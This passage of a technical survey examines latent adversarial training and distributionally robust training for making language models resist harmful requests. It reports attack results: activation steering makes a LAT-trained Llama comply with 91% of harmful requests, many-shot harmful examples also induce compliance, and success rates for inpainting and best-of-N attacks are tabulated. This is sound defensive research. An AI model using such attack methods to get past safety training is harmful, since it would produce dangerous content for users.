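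A developer can estimate how well the measured directions represent an unmeasured shift by leaving out one measured shift and checking how much of it the others account for. Suppose the region is built from the offsets of ten languages, and the left-out eleventh has an offset of length 3. If combinations of the ten account for 80% of its squared length, the remaining 20% is a movement of about 1.3 in other directions. A radius of 1.0 would be too small, but the 2.0 that Duddu and He use might be enough if the region extended far enough along the ten directions and individual texts added little. The developer could run the same check on subjects or tools, but success on an eleventh language would be weak evidence about long agent runs.

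### Letting the loss set the limit

Fu and Barez designed a version of LAT for rewording, a natural shift that should not change the answer. Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing, has no fixed radius. The adversary makes the edit as long as it can while keeping the loss on the correct answer close to its original value:

$$\max_\delta\|\delta\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\mathcal{L}_\delta-\mathcal{L}_0|\le\epsilon .$$

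Here ε limits the change in the loss. The limit is based on the assumption that a faithful paraphrase does not make the correct answer much less likely. If the edit breaks the limit, the search raises a penalty until the edit moves back within it. The outer step then trains the model to give the correct answer despite the edit.

This addresses the premise that the same answer must be right throughout the region, because the adversary has to avoid states where the model assigns the correct answer a low probability. But the rewordings that most need attention are the ones that make the model answer badly, and the region excludes them if they raise the loss beyond the limit.

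In practice, the limit hardly controlled the edit's length. Fu and Barez tried limits of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, and with all three the average edit grew steadily during the search. A tighter limit mainly raised the penalty. The number of search steps may therefore have determined the size of the region more than the loss did.

The gains were small. Fu and Barez reworded requests and had another model compare the answers with GPT-4's. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won against GPT-4.

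| Model | Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | LAT | Latent adversarial paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Average over paraphrases | 15.4% | 15.0% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Worst paraphrase | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Average over paraphrases | 12.6% | 12.1% | 14.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Worst paraphrase | 0.01% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

The paraphrasing method had a clearer advantage in preserving general ability. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, LAT lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 80.3% to 62.8%, while the paraphrasing method left it at 81.0%. The drop from LAT was much smaller on the other general tests and with Mistral, so this result may be unusual.

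### Searching only reachable activations

A University of Oxford master's project proposal, *Enhancing safety alignment in LLMs via realistic latent adversarial training*, argues that the ball is both too large and too small. The ball includes activations that no prompt can produce, so the model loses ability by being trained to resist attacks that cannot happen. To limit this loss, developers keep the adversary close to known harmful prompts, which leaves out real attacks further away. The proposal would push or force the adversary towards activations that prompts can produce, and then let it search more widely. It gives no results and does not specify how to test whether a prompt can produce a given activation.

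Limiting a training region to activations that some prompt produces exactly would be too strict. A model with a limited context window has a finite number of possible prompts, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) study steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They prove, under mild assumptions including smooth activation functions, that an activation shifted by a random vector has zero probability of exactly matching any prompt's activation. The result also holds for a vector computed as the difference between two average activations, such as a language offset.

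Mishra and colleagues also consider a vector chosen to turn one prompt's activation into another's at a single token. The activations would almost surely differ again at the next token. An adversary restricted to exactly reachable states would therefore have to search through actual prompts, which LAT was meant to avoid. A practical method has to allow states close enough to a reachable one, and they leave the question of how close for later work.

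In experiments on three small models, they tried every token in the vocabulary at each position, looking for one that would reproduce a given activation. This recovered the original prompt from unedited activations but found no match for steered ones. When they instead took the token that came closest to matching each steered activation, they usually got the original prompt back. This suggests that steering had moved the activations away from those of the original text without bringing them closer to those of a different text.

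In a second experiment, up to 64 examples of harmful requests and answers preceded a new harmful request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B often complied, as it did under steering. But the examples moved its activations further from the steered ones. A region built around the steering direction could therefore miss a real prompt that causes the same failure.

Mishra and colleagues also tested a version of Llama-3-8B trained with LAT. It complied with none of 572 harmful requests, even when the researchers forced its reply to begin with "Here", but steering made it comply with 91% of them. If steered states are far from anything a prompt can produce, more training against them could be wasteful.

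Another way to keep training realistic is to add more real prompts and put a region around each. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, do this with a diffusion language model, which can fill in a missing part of a text from what comes after it as well as before. Given a harmful reply, the diffusion model writes prompts that could have led to it. For each harmful behaviour, they generated 1,000 prompts, tested them on the target model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 that worked best, which gave 1,600 training prompts in total. They then trained the target model while an adversary edited the prompts' embeddings.

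The results below are for Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful behaviours. The inpainting attack uses prompts generated by a diffusion model, and the best-of-N attack tries many random variations of a request. XSTest measures whether a model still answers harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training | Inpainting succeeds | Best-of-N succeeds | At least one of five attacks succeeds | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
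| None | 98% | 99% | 100% | 0.660 |
| LAT | 94% | 0% | 94% | 0.444 |
| Embedding edits only | 88% | 0% | 88% | 0.464 |
| Generated prompts only | 23% | 88% | 88% | 0.536 |
| Generated prompts and embedding edits | 32% | 0% | 36% | 0.464 |

Generated prompts and embedding edits protected against different attacks, which is good evidence that a developer needs both more centres and a search around each one. Prompt quality also mattered. Training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour stopped inpainting 78% of the time, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective.

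The improvement on inpainting was measured partly on the kind of prompt used in training. Hu and colleagues point to translation and past-tense rewording as natural inputs that defeat existing defences, but neither is among the five attacks in these results. They also set the radius to infinity and limited the adversary only by its number of steps, so there is no finite radius to compare with a measured shift.

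Their theorem bounds the difference between the average adversarial loss on real prompts and on generated ones. If the loss never exceeds M, this difference is at most 2Mτ, where τ measures how much the two sets of prompts differ on a scale from 0 to 1. If 5% of real prompts are in Swahili and the diffusion model never generates Swahili, τ is at least 0.05, so the bound is at least 0.1M. Using more centres improves coverage of the texts a generator can produce, but training may still miss a shift that doesn't appear in those texts.

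### Limiting average movement

Distributionally robust training requires less than the coverage claim does. It limits how far the deployment distribution as a whole can differ from the training distribution, and is meant to keep the average loss low on every distribution within that limit.

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) uses a Wasserstein limit, usually on the average squared distance that examples move. Suppose the limit is 1. If 5% of deployment texts were in a new language and each moved by 3, while the rest didn't move, the average would be 0.45, which is within the limit. A ball would need a radius of 3 to include those texts. If every text changed language, the average would be 9, far above the limit.

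Searching through all possible distributions sounds hopeless, but it reduces to a search around each example. Write P₀ for the training distribution, P for the new one, W for the squared-distance form of the Wasserstein distance, and ρ for the limit. Then

$$\sup_{W(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{P}[\mathcal{L}(z)]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\sup_{z'}\big(\mathcal{L}(z')-\gamma\|z'-z\|_2^2\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

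The left side is the worst average loss on any permitted distribution. On the right, an adversary moves each example z to a new point z′, and its score is the increase in loss minus γ times the squared distance. If γ is 0.1, moving an example a distance of 3 benefits the adversary only if it raises the loss by more than 0.9. The discussion of Jermyn's proposal includes a similar suggestion, to replace the Surgeon's fixed limit with a growing penalty.

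To train, the developer chooses γ, lets the adversary take gradient steps on the loss minus the penalty, and updates the model on the resulting examples. If the loss changes smoothly and γ is large enough, the penalised search has a single peak, so gradient steps can find the worst point. This partly justifies the assumption that the adversary finds the worst edit, which a short search in a ball cannot guarantee. Sinha and colleagues could then calculate an upper limit on the average loss for new data, apart from an error term that shrinks with more training examples.

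A large γ also keeps the adversary close to the training examples, so the guarantee applies only to small or moderate shifts. With a small γ, the method becomes a heuristic, like other adversarial training. On images of handwritten digits, it matched or beat other methods against small attacks but did worse against large ones. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about as long as other adversarial methods took.

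The sharp jumps that Janiak and colleagues found could be a serious obstacle for a language model, because a loss that changes abruptly needs a very large γ, which might allow only tiny movements. Sinha and colleagues also warn that the error term in their bound may be too large for security-critical uses.

The larger problem for safety is that the guarantee covers only the average loss. If the loss is 1 for a catastrophic reply and 0 otherwise, a model with a worst-case average of 0.02 can still fail every time on 2% of inputs. A Wasserstein limit applies to shifts in any direction, so it can include a shift that nobody has measured, but a developer cannot know whether a shift falls within the limit without measuring it.

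Several newer methods apply Wasserstein limits to the preference data used to train language models. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) uses the same reduction to a penalised search around each example. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) combines a Wasserstein limit with DPO and applies it to GPT-2 and LLaMA models. In *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (2025), the limit applies to a single number, the gap in reward between a preferred reply and a rejected one for a fixed prompt. Because the prompt is fixed, that limit does not protect against a change of language. To apply Wasserstein limits to the shifts measured earlier, a developer would have to define the distance on activations at an edited layer and estimate ρ from real deployment text.
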